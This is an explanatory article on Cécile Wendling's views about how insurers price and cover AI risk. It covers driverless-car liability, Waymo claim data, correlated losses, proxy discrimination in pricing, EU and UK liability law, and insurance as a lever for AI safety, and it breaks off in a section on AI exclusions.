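# Cécile Wendling on insurers' role in managing AI risk and liability

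## Who Cécile Wendling is and how insurance works

Cécile Wendling is a French sociologist who studies risks and crises. For more than five years she led foresight, the organised study of possible futures, at the French insurer AXA, and from 2018 she sat on the expert group that advised the European Commission on artificial intelligence. During those years she spoke publicly about who should pay when an AI system injures someone or destroys something, and whether an insurer can take on the cost.

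### From crisis research to AXA

Wendling gave her fullest account of her own career in *Assurance et nouvelles technologies* ("Insurance and new technologies", 2017), a talk to a management seminar in Paris. She described completing a doctorate in political and social sciences, then working at the Ministry of Defence while officials were drafting a White Paper on defence and security. The drafters had found too little anticipation and strategic thinking about future risks. She then joined the strategic research institute of the École militaire in Paris. Her doctorate came from the European University Institute and dealt with how the EU manages crises, according to the author note in *Anticipating the Future of Cyber-attacks* (Wendling, Cousin and Ducos, 2021). She kept to that subject for some years, and contributed a chapter, *The development of European Union emergency and crisis management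 structures* (2012), to a book on European homeland security.

After the 2011 accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, Wendling worked with Olivier Borraz of the Centre de sociologie des organisations, a research centre of Sciences Po and France's national research agency, CNRS. They studied how a similar accident might happen in France and how to anticipate it. Such disasters are so rare that statisticians have almost no data on them, and Wendling said the study drew her towards foresight.

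Hugues de Jouvenel then brought her into Futuribles, a Paris think tank that studies the future, where she worked for ministries and large companies. One of them was AXA, which she advised for two years on a programme called AXA 2030 before the company hired her as head of foresight. In May 2017 she said she had joined AXA three years earlier. Her post was first in a unit devoted to AI and data, and moved to the strategy department after a year. Newton Media's *Cécile Wendling*, a 2017 conference biography, instead lists the post under corporate responsibility and public affairs. If that is right, speaking for AXA in public was nearly part of her job.

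She remained an associate researcher at the Centre de sociologie des organisations and taught foresight while working at AXA. *Cécile WENDLING*, her 2019 speaker biography from the French economics conference Les Rencontres Économiques, also lists a report for the OECD on big data in crisis management and articles in three journals on risk and crises. She is therefore a sociologist by training, not a lawyer or an actuary (a specialist in the mathematics of pricing risk). Her remarks on liability and prices are best read as those of a well-placed observer inside an insurer.

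The same biography lists her as a board member of Impact AI, a French association that brings companies together on responsible AI, and as a member of the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI. The Commission appointed the group's 52 members in June 2018. Telecompaper's *EC launches AI Alliance, names 52-strong AI expert group* (2018) listed AXA among the members' employers, alongside Google, IBM and BMW, so she probably got her seat through her employer. According to the Commission, the group produced ethics guidelines with seven requirements for trustworthy AI in its first year, followed by 33 recommendations on policy and investment. The group wrote these texts collectively, so they don't show what she herself argued for.

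Between 2019 and early 2021, Wendling moved from foresight to security at AXA. Caulier (2021), in *We need preventive measures to prevent cyber crises*, interviewed her as the company's head of security strategy, threat anticipation and research. While working in security, she also joined the advisory board of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Polytechnique Insights' *Cécile Wendling*. She has since left AXA. SOIF's *Cécile Wendling*, an undated biography from the School of International Futures, lists her current post as managing director of Pan-or-amiques. It also lists research at Sciences Po's crisis lab, teaching at several French institutions and work as a civilian expert in NATO crisis exercises. Pan-or-amiques is a foresight consultancy, according to Futuribles' *WENDLING Cécile*, and she has returned to Futuribles as a scientific adviser. Olivier Desbiey is now AXA's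 head of foresight (Desbiey, in *What if... we experienced the future?*, introduces the seventh AXA Foresight Report), so the company's recent foresight reports are not a guide to her opinions.

### The record of her views

No book or long article by her on insuring AI has come to light. Her views have to be pieced together from talks, interviews and other people's notes:

- December 2016: a video interview at an insurance technology conference. The trade publication summarised it in a few sentences in Intelligent Insurer's *AXA’s Cécile Wendling predicts the transformation of re/insurance* (2016). She saw insurers moving from historical statistics to real-time analysis, and her examples were satellite data and telematics (measuring how someone drives through a phone or a device in the car).
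- 17 May 2017: the talk at the École de Paris du management, with questions from the audience. Élisabeth Bourguinat wrote the minutes, in the first person, and the school issued them that October.
- September 2017: a panel at SCOR, a French reinsurer (a company that insures insurers). The company printed a summary in SCOR's *Risk Management Implications and Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2018).
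- 29 November 2017: a keynote on AXA's relations with its customers and its funding of research on responsible AI. The organiser's abstract is in KuppingerCole's *How Is a Global Insurance Leader Reconsidering Its Client Relationships* (2017).
- 2018: a talk at the European Data Ethics Forum. Dansk IT's *Cecile Wendling* is an advance notice, so it is evidence of what she planned to cover (ethical algorithms, smart cars, connected devices) and not of what she said.
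- 24 September 2018: a direct quotation in AXA Research Fund's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018).
- 2019: an interview for AXA.
- 3 March 2021: the interview with Caulier, a journalist, in question-and-answer form. Its subject is insurance against cyberattacks and computer failures.
- 29 September 2021: the article on cyberattacks by Wendling and colleagues, made up of short fictional scenarios with commentary.

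The École de Paris minutes matter most because they are the longest of these documents and the only one in which Wendling argues at length and then answers questions. They are still one writer's version of a talk, and at least one figure in them is wrong. They put the maximum fine under the EU's data protection law at 5% of a company's worldwide turnover, but the law sets it at 4%, the figure in SCOR's glossary. The error could be Wendling's or Bourguinat's, but either way the minutes are more reliable for her reasoning than for exact numbers.

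SCOR's summary covers several speakers and does not always make clear who is talking. Its most relevant passage for AI is the statement that insurers will be "insuring AI" as well as using it, and will need databases of AI accidents to set prices. The summary does not attribute this statement to anyone. It is probably Wendling's, because it comes shortly after a paragraph that opens with her name and matches what she had told the Paris seminar four months earlier, that insurers need past data before they can cover driverless cars. Two note-takers, one at each event, also recorded her warning that a car's colour can act as a stand-in for the driver's sex and let an algorithm discriminate by accident, so she almost certainly used that example.

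At the seminar, Wendling often said "we". She said there was a firm conviction "at AXA" that an insurer's role is to share risks among its customers, not to sort them so as to exclude the least attractive ones. She clearly supported this idea, but she presented it as the company's. The 2018 quotation and the 2019 interview may also reflect her employer's views, since her employer published both.

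In 2018, Wendling told the AXA Research Fund that the public debate over AI had become polarised between "solutionists", who expect AI to solve all of society's problems, and people with an "apocalyptic" vision, in which AI threatens human autonomy. She called the subject complex and many-sided and asked for a "truly holistic" treatment of it.

This argument is thin, because she named nobody in either camp, and the existence of two extreme positions doesn't show that both are mistaken. But she did take the dangers seriously. In her talk of May 2017 she had asked the audience to imagine a phone that won't authorise its owner to go home until he has walked enough steps, which would threaten his autonomy. Three years after the complaint, Wendling and colleagues imagined a bank robbery in 2028 by criminals with little technical skill, who use an AI tool to find unknown software flaws. She seems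 to have preferred specific dangers to general verdicts. That habit suits an insurer, who can work with a particular kind of loss, its likelihood and its cost, but not with a claim like "AI will ruin us".

### Premiums, pooling and liability

Under an insurance policy, the customer pays the insurer a premium, and in return the insurer pays out if a loss of the kind described in the policy occurs.

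Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1% chance, every year, of losing €20,000. The expected cost for each of them is

0.01 × €20,000 = €200 a year.

In a given year, 99 people in 100 lose nothing and one loses €20,000, so no one's loss matches that average. But an insurer that covers all 10,000 can expect about 100 losses a year, costing about €2 million in total, or €200 per customer. Pooling means that many policyholders share their losses, so each pays a small, certain sum instead of risking a large one.

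The actual number of losses will vary around 100. If the losses are independent of one another, the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is the square root of 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99, which is very nearly 10. In about 19 years out of 20, the pool will have between 80 and 120 losses, and the cost per member will be between €160 and €240. This follows from the law of large numbers, by which the average of many independent events settles close to its expected value. Wendling told the seminar that insurance used to rest entirely on this law and on statistics, before apps and sensors began to give insurers detailed data on individual customers.

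The premium has to be higher than €200 because the insurer must pay its staff, earn a return for its owners and keep a reserve for bad years. At €250 each, the pool collects €2.5 million, enough for 125 losses. Before running costs, the pool would fall short in fewer than one year in a hundred. The customer pays €50 a year more than the expected loss, which is sensible for anyone who would be ruined by a €20,000 bill.

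Small pools work much less well. Wendling described Teambrella, an application that lets a group of friends who drive carefully set up a common pot instead of sharing risks with worse drivers. If ten people from the example each put in €200, the pot holds €2,000. The chance that at least one of them has a loss during the year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or a little under 10%, in which case the pot is at least €18,000 short. Careful drivers would have a lower risk than 1%, but one serious accident would still empty the pot. Wendling observed that large insurers often back these schemes and cover losses too big for a small group.

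Even a large pool works only if two assumptions in the example hold. First, the insurer must know that the risk is 1%, which it normally learns from a loss history, meaning past records of how often a kind of harm occurs and what it costs. If the true figure is 2%, the insurer collects its €2.5 million and owes around €4 million. Second, the losses must be largely independent. If a single event with a 1% chance of happening each year would strike all 10,000 customers at once, the expected cost is still €200 each, but the bill when it happens is €200 million. Insurers call these correlated losses. Caulier asked Wendling about a similar case, a "cyberpandemic", in which a computer crisis spreads through the economy as Covid-19 did. She answered that it would call for a pool of public and private money, like those for major natural disasters.

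In the examples so far, the policyholder is also the victim. Liability insurance instead covers what the policyholder owes to people it has harmed. If the €20,000 is damage that a driver does to a cyclist, the arithmetic stays the same, but the money goes to the cyclist, who did not choose the insurer and has no say in the terms of the policy. If the driver had no cover, the cyclist's compensation would depend on whether the driver had €20,000. Governments make liability insurance compulsory for motorists largely for that reason. In the same interview, Wendling cited this rule as the kind of legal decision that insurance against cyber risks would also need.

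With liability cover, the insurer must also predict how the law will assign responsibility. For a kitchen fire, it needs to know how often kitchens burn and what repairs cost. For the injured cyclist's claim, the driver, the insurers or a court must also settle whether the driver was at fault and how much he owes. If the brakes failed because of a defect, the manufacturer and its insurer may have to pay the same €20,000, and the driver's insurer may owe nothing. An insurer with excellent accident statistics can therefore still misjudge its costs if it misjudges the law.

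## When harm caused by AI can be insured, and who is liable

An insurer can't price cover for the injured cyclist's claim until it has judged how often such accidents happen and who will be legally liable. Driverless cars make both harder to judge, and Wendling used them as her main example when she asked the Paris seminar in May 2017 how anyone would insure artificial intelligence.

### Her argument of 2017

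Wendling said that every major innovation had brought new forms of insurance and could not have developed without them. Navigators, for example, explored the world because someone would insure their ships. Driverless cars also needed insurance, but insurers estimate a risk from past losses, and they still knew very little about how these cars might malfunction.

Shipping is an awkward example for Wendling because merchants in Genoa were insuring ships and cargoes by the fourteenth century, some three hundred years before mathematicians worked out the theory of probability. Their insurers priced voyages by judgement. Insurers therefore don't strictly need a loss history, although having one lets them charge less for uncertainty and cover larger sums.

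Her claim that innovations cannot spread without insurance is also too strong. Jia, Eling and Wang (2025), in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, a report for the insurers' research body the Geneva Association, note that cyber insurance caught on only years after the internet arrived. The first cyber policies, in the late 1990s, covered little and paid only small sums. Her claim holds up better for cars, because most governments require motorists to have liability insurance, so a car that no insurer will cover generally can't be driven on the road.

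Wendling said insurers had built their business on people who buy a car and insure it. In most scenarios, people would use driverless cars without owning them, so insurers would cover whole fleets, which she called very different. The cover would also have to include the cars' interactions with road infrastructure and other vehicles. If something malfunctioned, the manufacturer, the developer or the town that had installed the sensors might be at fault.

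So far she has been right about fleets. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, sells rides rather than cars. But a fleet also makes fault easier to settle than she suggested. Waymo both develops the driving system and runs the service, so a pedestrian injured by one of its cars has an obvious company to claim against. The cars also navigate mainly by their own sensors and maps, so the town has a smaller role than she gave it.

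Wendling also argued that AI could blur the boundaries between kinds of insurance. She imagined a building worker who uses robotic arms to lift loads, borrows them one evening to help a friend move house, and is hurt when they malfunction. It is unclear whether the accident belongs to his work or his private life, and whether property or health insurance should pay. Much the same questions would arise if he had borrowed an ordinary drill, but AI makes the cause harder to establish because the man and the software were moving the load together. Her other example was more speculative. If self-driving cars meant that people no longer had to stay sober for the drive home, they might drink more, and life insurers might have to revise their mortality tables.

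At the SCOR panel that September, Wendling used a more everyday example, in which a navigation system sends a driver the wrong way and an accident follows. The question is whether the driver or the application is at fault. According to SCOR, she said that such cases called for a decision tree, a fixed sequence of questions, to determine who was responsible and whether the impact was critical and physical. SCOR's summary doesn't list the questions, but they would probably include whether the direction was actually wrong, whether a careful driver would have seen the danger in time, and whether the driver had ignored a map update.

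The idea is practical, since French motor insurers already settle many ordinary collisions among themselves with a standard table of cases. But a decision tree works only as well as people can answer its questions, and here much of the evidence would be in the application company's records.

### What the driverless-car record can tell an insurer

Insurers now have a loss history for at least one driving system. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared liability claims against Waymo's cars with claims against human drivers in the same areas. Over 25.3 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars led to nine property damage claims and two injury claims, according to Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*. Those totals were 88% and 92% below the human rates. Compared with newer human-driven cars with features such as automatic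 emergency braking, Waymo's cars had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims per mile (Waymo, 2024).

Based on the percentages, human drivers would have caused about 75 property claims and 25 injury claims over the same distance. With only two actual injury claims, the true long-run average could plausibly be anywhere from 0.25 to seven. Even seven is far below 25, so the comparison with human drivers holds up. But two claims are very few to base a premium on, because the highest plausible average is about thirty times the lowest.

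Waymo's own researchers helped write that study. A more independent check came in July 2026 from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund. It found that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million driverless miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, as TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and only 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

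Waymo's latest figures cover much more driving, 271 million miles. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reports the company's estimate that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over that distance than human drivers would have had. Waymo puts the reduction at 82%, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). These figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers. Wendling was right when she said that insurers knew very little about the malfunctions of driverless cars, but this is no longer true of Waymo's cars on the streets where they have driven most.

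How much does this record tell an insurer about another city, or about next month's software? Actuaries handle the first problem with a "credibility" weight, the share of a price that rests on a customer's own record and not on the average of all customers. In its classical form the weight is

Z = w / (w + K),

where w is the amount of experience, here miles driven, and K is large when a city's results are erratic and small when cities really do differ from one another. Jang applied this formula to 648 Waymo crashes in four American cities between June 2025 and April 2026. Austin had 10.15 crashes per million miles, against 5.59 for the four cities together. But with only about 7 million miles behind it, Austin's record earned a weight of 0.12, so the estimate for Austin fell to

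0.12 × 10.15 + 0.88 × 5.59 ≈ 6.1.

Phoenix had the most miles, about 47 million, but its record still received a weight of only 0.46. The crash data include accidents that were not Waymo's fault, so the crash rates are about ten times as high as the rate of liability claims in the Swiss Re study. For a city where Waymo has not driven, the estimates are too wide to be much use. Jang's model puts Boston between 0.14 and 8.3 crashes per million miles.

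Software is harder to account for because a company can change the driving system in all its cars with a single release, whereas the human drivers in a city change slowly. Jang therefore treats each release as a sudden change in risk and gives each version its own term in the model. The public data aren't enough to measure the size of these changes, because they distinguish only three versions and about 99% of the crashes belong to one of them. Insurers shouldn't discard data from earlier miles after every update, since most of the system usually stays the same. But they need evidence from the developer about what has changed, which the accident record doesn't provide.

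Jang also warned that the model might miss dangers specific to automated driving, such as construction zones. Waymo's cars had a very good record on average, but five months after the warning, Sataua reports, repeated incidents in construction zones led California to bar them from freeways as an "imminent hazard", and the company paused driverless freeway rides across the country.

### When one fault reaches every customer

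Waymo's cars run closely related software, so a fault in one may be present in all of them. The freeway pause also illustrates this problem, which a longer record would not solve.

If all 10,000 customers in the pool used software with a 1% yearly chance of a fault that hit every one of them, the insurer's expected cost would still be €2 million a year, but it would have to pay €200 million in a year when the fault occurred. The standard deviation of its yearly bill would be about €20 million, compared with about €200,000 if the losses were independent.

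Pooling does not reduce correlated losses of this kind. If the insurer quadruples its pool to 40,000 customers, the spread of independent losses per customer halves, but the bill for the shared fault rises to €800 million and the probability of that fault stays at 1%.

The insurer must also have enough money available to pay claims. If investors want an extra 5% a year for putting €200 million at risk, that adds €10 million to the insurer's costs, or €1,000 for each of the 10,000 customers, on top of the €200 in expected claims per customer. Cover would then cost about €1,200, compared with €250 if losses were independent, and many customers would go without. The insurer could cap its total payout, but then some victims would get only part of what they are owed. It could also pass some of the risk to reinsurers, which works as long as the same fault does not hit the reinsurers' other clients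 too.

Past data are a poor guide here. If a fault has a 1% chance of occurring each year, an insurer will go ten years without seeing it about nine times in ten. If the chance is 5%, that will still happen about six times in ten. After ten clean years, the insurer can hardly tell which case it faces, though the second calls for five times the premium. Waymo's 271 million miles are good evidence about ordinary crashes but much weaker evidence about the chance that an update fails across the whole fleet.

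The minutes of Wendling's talk don't record why she thought insuring fleets would be so different. Correlated losses are a better reason than the change of ownership, since companies had insured fleets of ordinary lorries and taxis for decades. She came closest to addressing correlated losses in a 2021 answer about a "cyberpandemic", for which she wanted a pool of public and private money.

### Generative AI

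Companies that use generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code, face the same difficulty more severely, because thousands of them may rely on a handful of models. Jia and colleagues assess whether generative AI is insurable, meaning whether an insurer can estimate the risk, spread it and sell cover at a price that buyers will pay. They use nine criteria that Baruch Berliner published in 1982. Five are actuarial: whether losses occur at random, how large the worst loss could be, how large the average loss is, how often losses occur, and whether the customer knows much more than the insurer. The other four concern premiums, limits on cover, public policy and the law.

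The most serious obstacles Jia and colleagues find are all actuarial. Losses can spread quickly from one policyholder to the next and affect several kinds of insurance at once. Historical data are scarce. Insurers struggle to check how a customer manages a system whose workings are secret, and a contributor from the Japanese insurer Tokio Marine adds that it is hard to choose when to assess a model that keeps changing. Older kinds of AI, built for narrow tasks such as classification, do better on the same criteria. Jia and colleagues admit that the ratings are subjective, and they expect losses to become frequent enough to estimate in the medium term. That would help an insurer price ordinary errors, but it would be little help in pricing the rare failure of a model that half its customers use.

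Demand looks strong. In February 2025 the association surveyed 600 businesses, 100 in each of the six largest insurance markets. More than 90% saw a need for cover against the risks of generative AI, and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. Jia and colleagues call this willingness surprisingly high and advise caution. The survey included only firms that already used generative AI and had recently bought insurance, and their answers did not commit them to paying anything.

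The firms that had suffered severe AI failures were also keener to buy insurance. That could lead to adverse selection, in which an insurer is left with the costlier customers because the cheaper ones find better prices elsewhere. More than 60% of medium-sized and large firms believed that their existing policies covered generative AI, while some insurers were starting to exclude it.

### The law she saw coming and the law that arrived

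Wendling told the seminar that insurers were in the middle of an enormous legal and political debate and were talking to the European Commission about liability for robots. Britain and the Netherlands had begun to prepare legislation, and she expected that changes to national law would require revised international conventions. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which had assumed that every vehicle has a human driver, was revised as she expected. An amendment that allows for automated driving took effect in 2022. The Dutch law, in force since 2019, mainly governs road tests.

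In February 2017, three months before Wendling's talk, the European Parliament adopted a non-binding resolution on robotics. It asked the Commission to propose liability rules and to consider compulsory insurance for robots, with a fund to compensate victims where there was no cover. Parliament also suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. At the SCOR panel, Wendling cited the report behind the resolution, by Mady Delvaux, for its proposal of a European AI agency, but there is no record of what she thought of electronic persons. Electronic personhood would solve little by itself, because a robot could pay a victim only if someone had funded or insured it.

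The Commission's expert group, on which Wendling sat, urged lawmakers in its June 2019 policy recommendations not to give AI systems or robots legal personality. It considered legal personality incompatible with human responsibility and a source of moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the cost. It also wanted civil liability rules to guarantee adequate compensation, and said compulsory insurance might have to supplement them. In its April 2019 ethics guidelines, the group treated redress as part of accountability and said that people unjustly harmed by an AI system should have an accessible way to obtain a remedy. These views leave open how several companies should split compensation for the same harm.

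Britain answered Wendling's question about fault most directly. *Governing autonomous vehicles* (2018) describes a British bill that kept accidents involving driverless cars within ordinary motor insurance, so that victims would get their money sooner. At the time, no other country had taken a similar approach. The bill became the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018.

Suppose a self-driving car in Leeds hits a cyclist and causes £20,000 worth of injuries. Under the Act, the cyclist claims from the car's insurer. He must show that the car caused the accident while driving itself, but not that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. If he was riding without lights and a court considers him a quarter to blame, the insurer pays him £15,000. The insurer can then pursue anyone else who would have been liable to the cyclist, such as a manufacturer whose software failed to recognise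 him. If the owner didn't install an update he knew was critical for safety, the insurer still pays the cyclist, but the policy may allow it to recover the money from the owner.

The Act therefore lets the victim be paid while Wendling's question remains open. The insurer bears the expense of finding the culprit and the risk of failing. France already had a similar rule. Since 1985, the insurer of any vehicle involved in an accident has had to compensate injured pedestrians and cyclists, almost regardless of fault. Such rules are weakest when many vehicles share a defect, since insurers would have to pay thousands of victims before recovering anything from the manufacturer. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023) found that few jurisdictions had adopted liability rules specific to autonomous vehicles, and reports proposals to limit manufacturers' liability if they take reasonable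 precautions.

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims in which the victim must prove fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In certain cases, courts would also have presumed that a company's fault had caused the harmful output unless the company proved otherwise. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and did so later that year.

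The EU adopted a new Product Liability Directive in 2024. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products put on the market after that date. Manufacturers are liable for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. Jia and colleagues note that the 1985 directive left it unclear how far software counted as a product. The new one expressly includes software and AI systems. It also makes manufacturers liable for defects that their own updates introduce after the sale, so an insurer that covers a manufacturer will also be covering updates that have not yet been written.

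The directive would help in most of Wendling's cases. The driver misdirected by a navigation app could claim against its maker, and a court could order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If technical complexity made the defect excessively difficult to prove, the court could presume the app was defective. The driver would still have to show that a defect was at least likely, and his own carelessness could reduce the award. The building worker could claim against the maker of the robotic arms for his injury, whether he was at work or helping a friend, although his insurers might still argue over who pays first.

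The directive helps businesses much less, because only individuals can claim under it, and only for certain kinds of harm, such as injury or damage to private property. A company that loses money through a supplier's faulty AI must rely on its contract or on national law. Anyone who blames the town for its sensors must do the same, unless the town also made them.

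## How insurers' prices, conditions and refusals can change behaviour

When the law makes someone liable for accidents, that person's insurer has a reason to prevent them. The insurer can charge careful customers less, insist on precautions or refuse to cover a dangerous activity. Wendling's recorded remarks on this subject, nearly all from 2017, mostly concern insurers using AI to set prices for private customers. Other people have since argued that insurers could make the companies that build or use AI more careful by pricing their insurance in the same way. This argument extends her views, but there is no record of her making it.

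Wendling came closest to this subject when a member of the Paris audience said that insurers had long helped industrial clients reduce their risks, and asked whether AXA was using those skills to help private customers. She said it was, and that for driverless cars AXA had drawn heavily on what the aviation industry learned when it automated landings.

### Scoring drivers

In May 2017 Wendling described AXA Drive, a phone app that starts automatically when the user begins to drive. It rates how the user accelerates, brakes and takes corners, then awards points and a beginner, intermediate or advanced level. She said no insurer yet used such a tool to penalise customers, though some rewarded good drivers with cinema tickets or pizzas. That was probably true of France, but in the United States the insurer Progressive already charged higher premiums to some of the drivers it monitored.

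A free pizza is unlikely to change how anyone drives, but AXA had little basis for offering a larger reward. Wendling said the company hadn't used the app long enough to establish a correlation between scores and accidents. Suppose the average driver costs an insurer €200 a year in claims. The insurer can take €50 off the premiums of "advanced" drivers if they cost €150 each, but the same discount loses €45 per driver if they cost €195.

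Accidents are rare, so an insurer needs data on many drivers to detect a link between their scores and their accidents. If 5% of low scorers and 4% of high scorers have an accident in a year, an insurer with 1,000 drivers in each group would expect 50 accidents among the low scorers and 40 among the high scorers, a gap that chance alone could easily produce. With 20,000 drivers in each group, it would expect 1,000 and 800, a gap that chance would almost never produce. AXA would therefore probably have learned whether scores were linked to accidents once it had data on enough drivers.

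A correlation between gentle braking and few accidents would be enough to set prices, but not to make anyone safer. Caution may explain why some people both brake gently and have few accidents. A reckless driver who learns to brake gently for the discount may still text at the wheel.

Wendling also wondered whether the whole effort was in vain, since driverless cars would leave insurers covering "artificial error" instead of human error. A discount would then have to influence the company that makes the driving system, though the minutes don't record her drawing that conclusion.

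### Unexplained prices and hidden discrimination

Wendling told the seminar that an insurer should in principle be able to explain its prices to customers. She said this was getting harder because machine-learning models were changing which variables they used, and people were less and less able to supervise the models. She cited unnamed studies in which customers accepted fairly readily that an insurance agent's mood might affect their premium, but were much more reluctant to let a robot charge them €38.27 a month when their neighbour paid €25.12.

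The first customer pays 52% more, or about €158 a year. If he learns that €10 of the monthly gap comes from driving late at night, he can decide whether those trips are worth €10 a month. If he learns that the whole gap comes from his postcode, he knows his braking isn't the cause. If the insurer gives no reason, he can do little except try another insurer.

Her example of car colour concerns a price that has a reason, but one the law forbids. European insurers may not charge men and women different premiums. Suppose that women cost an insurer €180 a year on average and men €220, and that women own 70% of the white cars but only 30% of the black ones. The average cost is then

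0.7 × €180 + 0.3 × €220 = €192 for a white car

and €208 for a black one. A model that has no data on sex will still find the €16 difference and charge for it. Deleting the customers' sex from the data doesn't solve the problem, and it makes the discrimination harder to detect, because an auditor needs that information to compare what men and women pay.

Some variables that differ between the sexes also affect risk in their own right, and the European Commission's guidance on the ban on pricing by sex allows insurers to use them. If men drive more, they will pay more on average under a price per kilometre, but driving further does cause more accidents. Colour has no such effect on risk. Many variables fall between these two cases. According to the summary in SCOR's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the (Re)insurance Sector* (2018), Wendling conceded at her September 2017 panel that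 it was becoming harder to tell segmentation from discrimination.

### Her case for common standards

AXA was rewriting its code of ethics in 2017, but Wendling did not think one company's code would be enough. She wanted good practices to become shared professional standards, or even requirements for every insurer. Otherwise, if only one insurer stopped using a variable it considered unethical, or refused to sort customers into groups of fewer than ten, it would attract the customers its rivals rejected and might eventually have to leave the market.

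This is adverse selection. Suppose half of an insurer's customers are careful drivers who cost it €100 a year each and half are risky drivers who cost €300. The insurer refuses on principle to use the variable that tells them apart and charges everyone €200, which just covers the claims. A rival uses the variable and offers careful drivers cover for €150. The careful drivers leave, and the first insurer now collects €200 from each remaining customer and pays out €300, a loss of €100 per policy. If it raises its price to €300 to survive, the risky drivers pay what they would have paid had it used the variable from the start, so its refusal has protected nobody.

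If a rule binds every insurer, the rival can't make its offer and the price stays at €200. The European ban on pricing by sex works this way. But careful drivers still pay €100 more than they cost, and where insurance is optional some of them will go without, which raises the price for everyone else. Wendling's argument is therefore strongest for compulsory cover such as motor liability. Her arithmetic is right, though the argument also suits a large insurer like AXA, which would be glad to stop smaller rivals from taking its best customers.

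SCOR's summary also proposes internal or external audits to check models for bias. The proposal is probably Wendling's, since it comes right after remarks attributed to her about monitoring AI. Common standards would need audits, because in the example a rival that secretly used the banned variable would earn €50 a year on every careful driver it won from competitors. An external audit would be more convincing than an internal one, in which the company would have to report a practice that makes it money.

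### Would competition weaken safety conditions for AI companies?

Wendling's argument doesn't apply directly to AI companies. An insurer that gives up an informative variable knows less about its costs, whereas an effective safety condition reduces those costs.

Suppose a company uses an AI system to pay its invoices. Without safeguards, its insurer can expect to pay €80,000 a year for mistaken payments. If an employee approves the large ones, expected losses fall to €50,000, but the employee's time costs the company €20,000. Ignoring the insurers' own expenses, an insurer that requires approval can charge €50,000, bringing the company's total cost to €70,000. An insurer that doesn't require approval has to charge €80,000 to cover its claims, so the company chooses the stricter insurer.

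But the lax insurer may not know the risk. If it guesses that €60,000 is enough, it wins the customer and loses €20,000 a year on average. If claims are rare, it may not notice for years. Competition can therefore weaken safety conditions when insurers can't measure how much harm the conditions prevent. AXA had the same problem with its driving scores.

Insurers save money by preventing harm only if their customers would have to pay for it. If the law lets an AI company harm people without compensating them, its insurer has no claims to prevent. Weil and Arnold (2025) made this point in comments on a draft report to California about the most advanced AI models. The draft suggested that insurance alone would make companies bear the costs they impose on others, and Weil and Arnold replied that insurance probably wouldn't do this without liability.

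### The record of cyber insurance

Supporters of insurance as a form of AI regulation often cite fire insurance as a precedent. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, takes as its model Benjamin Franklin's Philadelphia, where insurance rewarded safer building. Dattani and Kvist founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, and Trout is a consultant to it, so all three have an interest in the idea. Fire insurers did help to make buildings safer. American fire underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and its model codes still shape building rules, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. But the codes have legal force only where state and local governments adopt them. The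 fire precedent therefore supports Wendling's preference for standards that bind everyone better than it supports leaving safety to competing insurers.

Insurance against cyberattacks is a closer precedent, and Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, finds it encouraging. In the 2010s insurers grew nervous because they couldn't assess the risk of attacks, and precautions such as multi-factor authentication, which adds a second proof of identity to the password, became standard. Insurers probably deserve some of the credit, since many came to require multi-factor authentication. But security experts had recommended it for years, and Riedenstein offers no evidence to separate the insurers' influence from theirs.

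Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) are much more sceptical in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*. According to CSIS's summary of their study of cyber insurance, insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of pressing customers to improve their security. The insurers set shallow requirements and enforced them inconsistently. By reimbursing ransoms, they arguably helped to finance the criminals.

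Both accounts can be right. An insurer can ask whether a company uses multi-factor authentication and get a fairly clear answer, and the precaution helps nearly every customer. It is much harder to check whether employees examine an AI system's output before acting on it. Insurers also can't simply reuse their cyber checklists. Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to provide underwriters with evidence about AI risks, says that standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). She has a commercial reason to stress this gap, but it is plausible, since a password policy won't stop a chatbot from promising a refund the company doesn't offer.

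Even supporters see a danger that outside verification of AI systems could turn into box-ticking. An AIUC employee raises this question in a reply to Schwarcz and Wolff from the Institute for Law & AI. Both sides agree that insurers need better data. Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to require standardised reports of AI incidents, while a July 2026 report by AIUC, several insurance firms and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI recommends a voluntary, anonymous database. Such data could help insurers set prices, as SCOR's summary had suggested. It could also show which precautions work, if each incident report recorded the precautions the company had taken.

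### Refusing to cover AI

An exclusion is a clause that removes a named kind of loss from an insurance policy's cover. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes much of the industry's policy wording, made three standard exclusions for generative AI available to American insurers. Jergler (2026) explains in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* that the broadest removes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, from a company's general liability policy.

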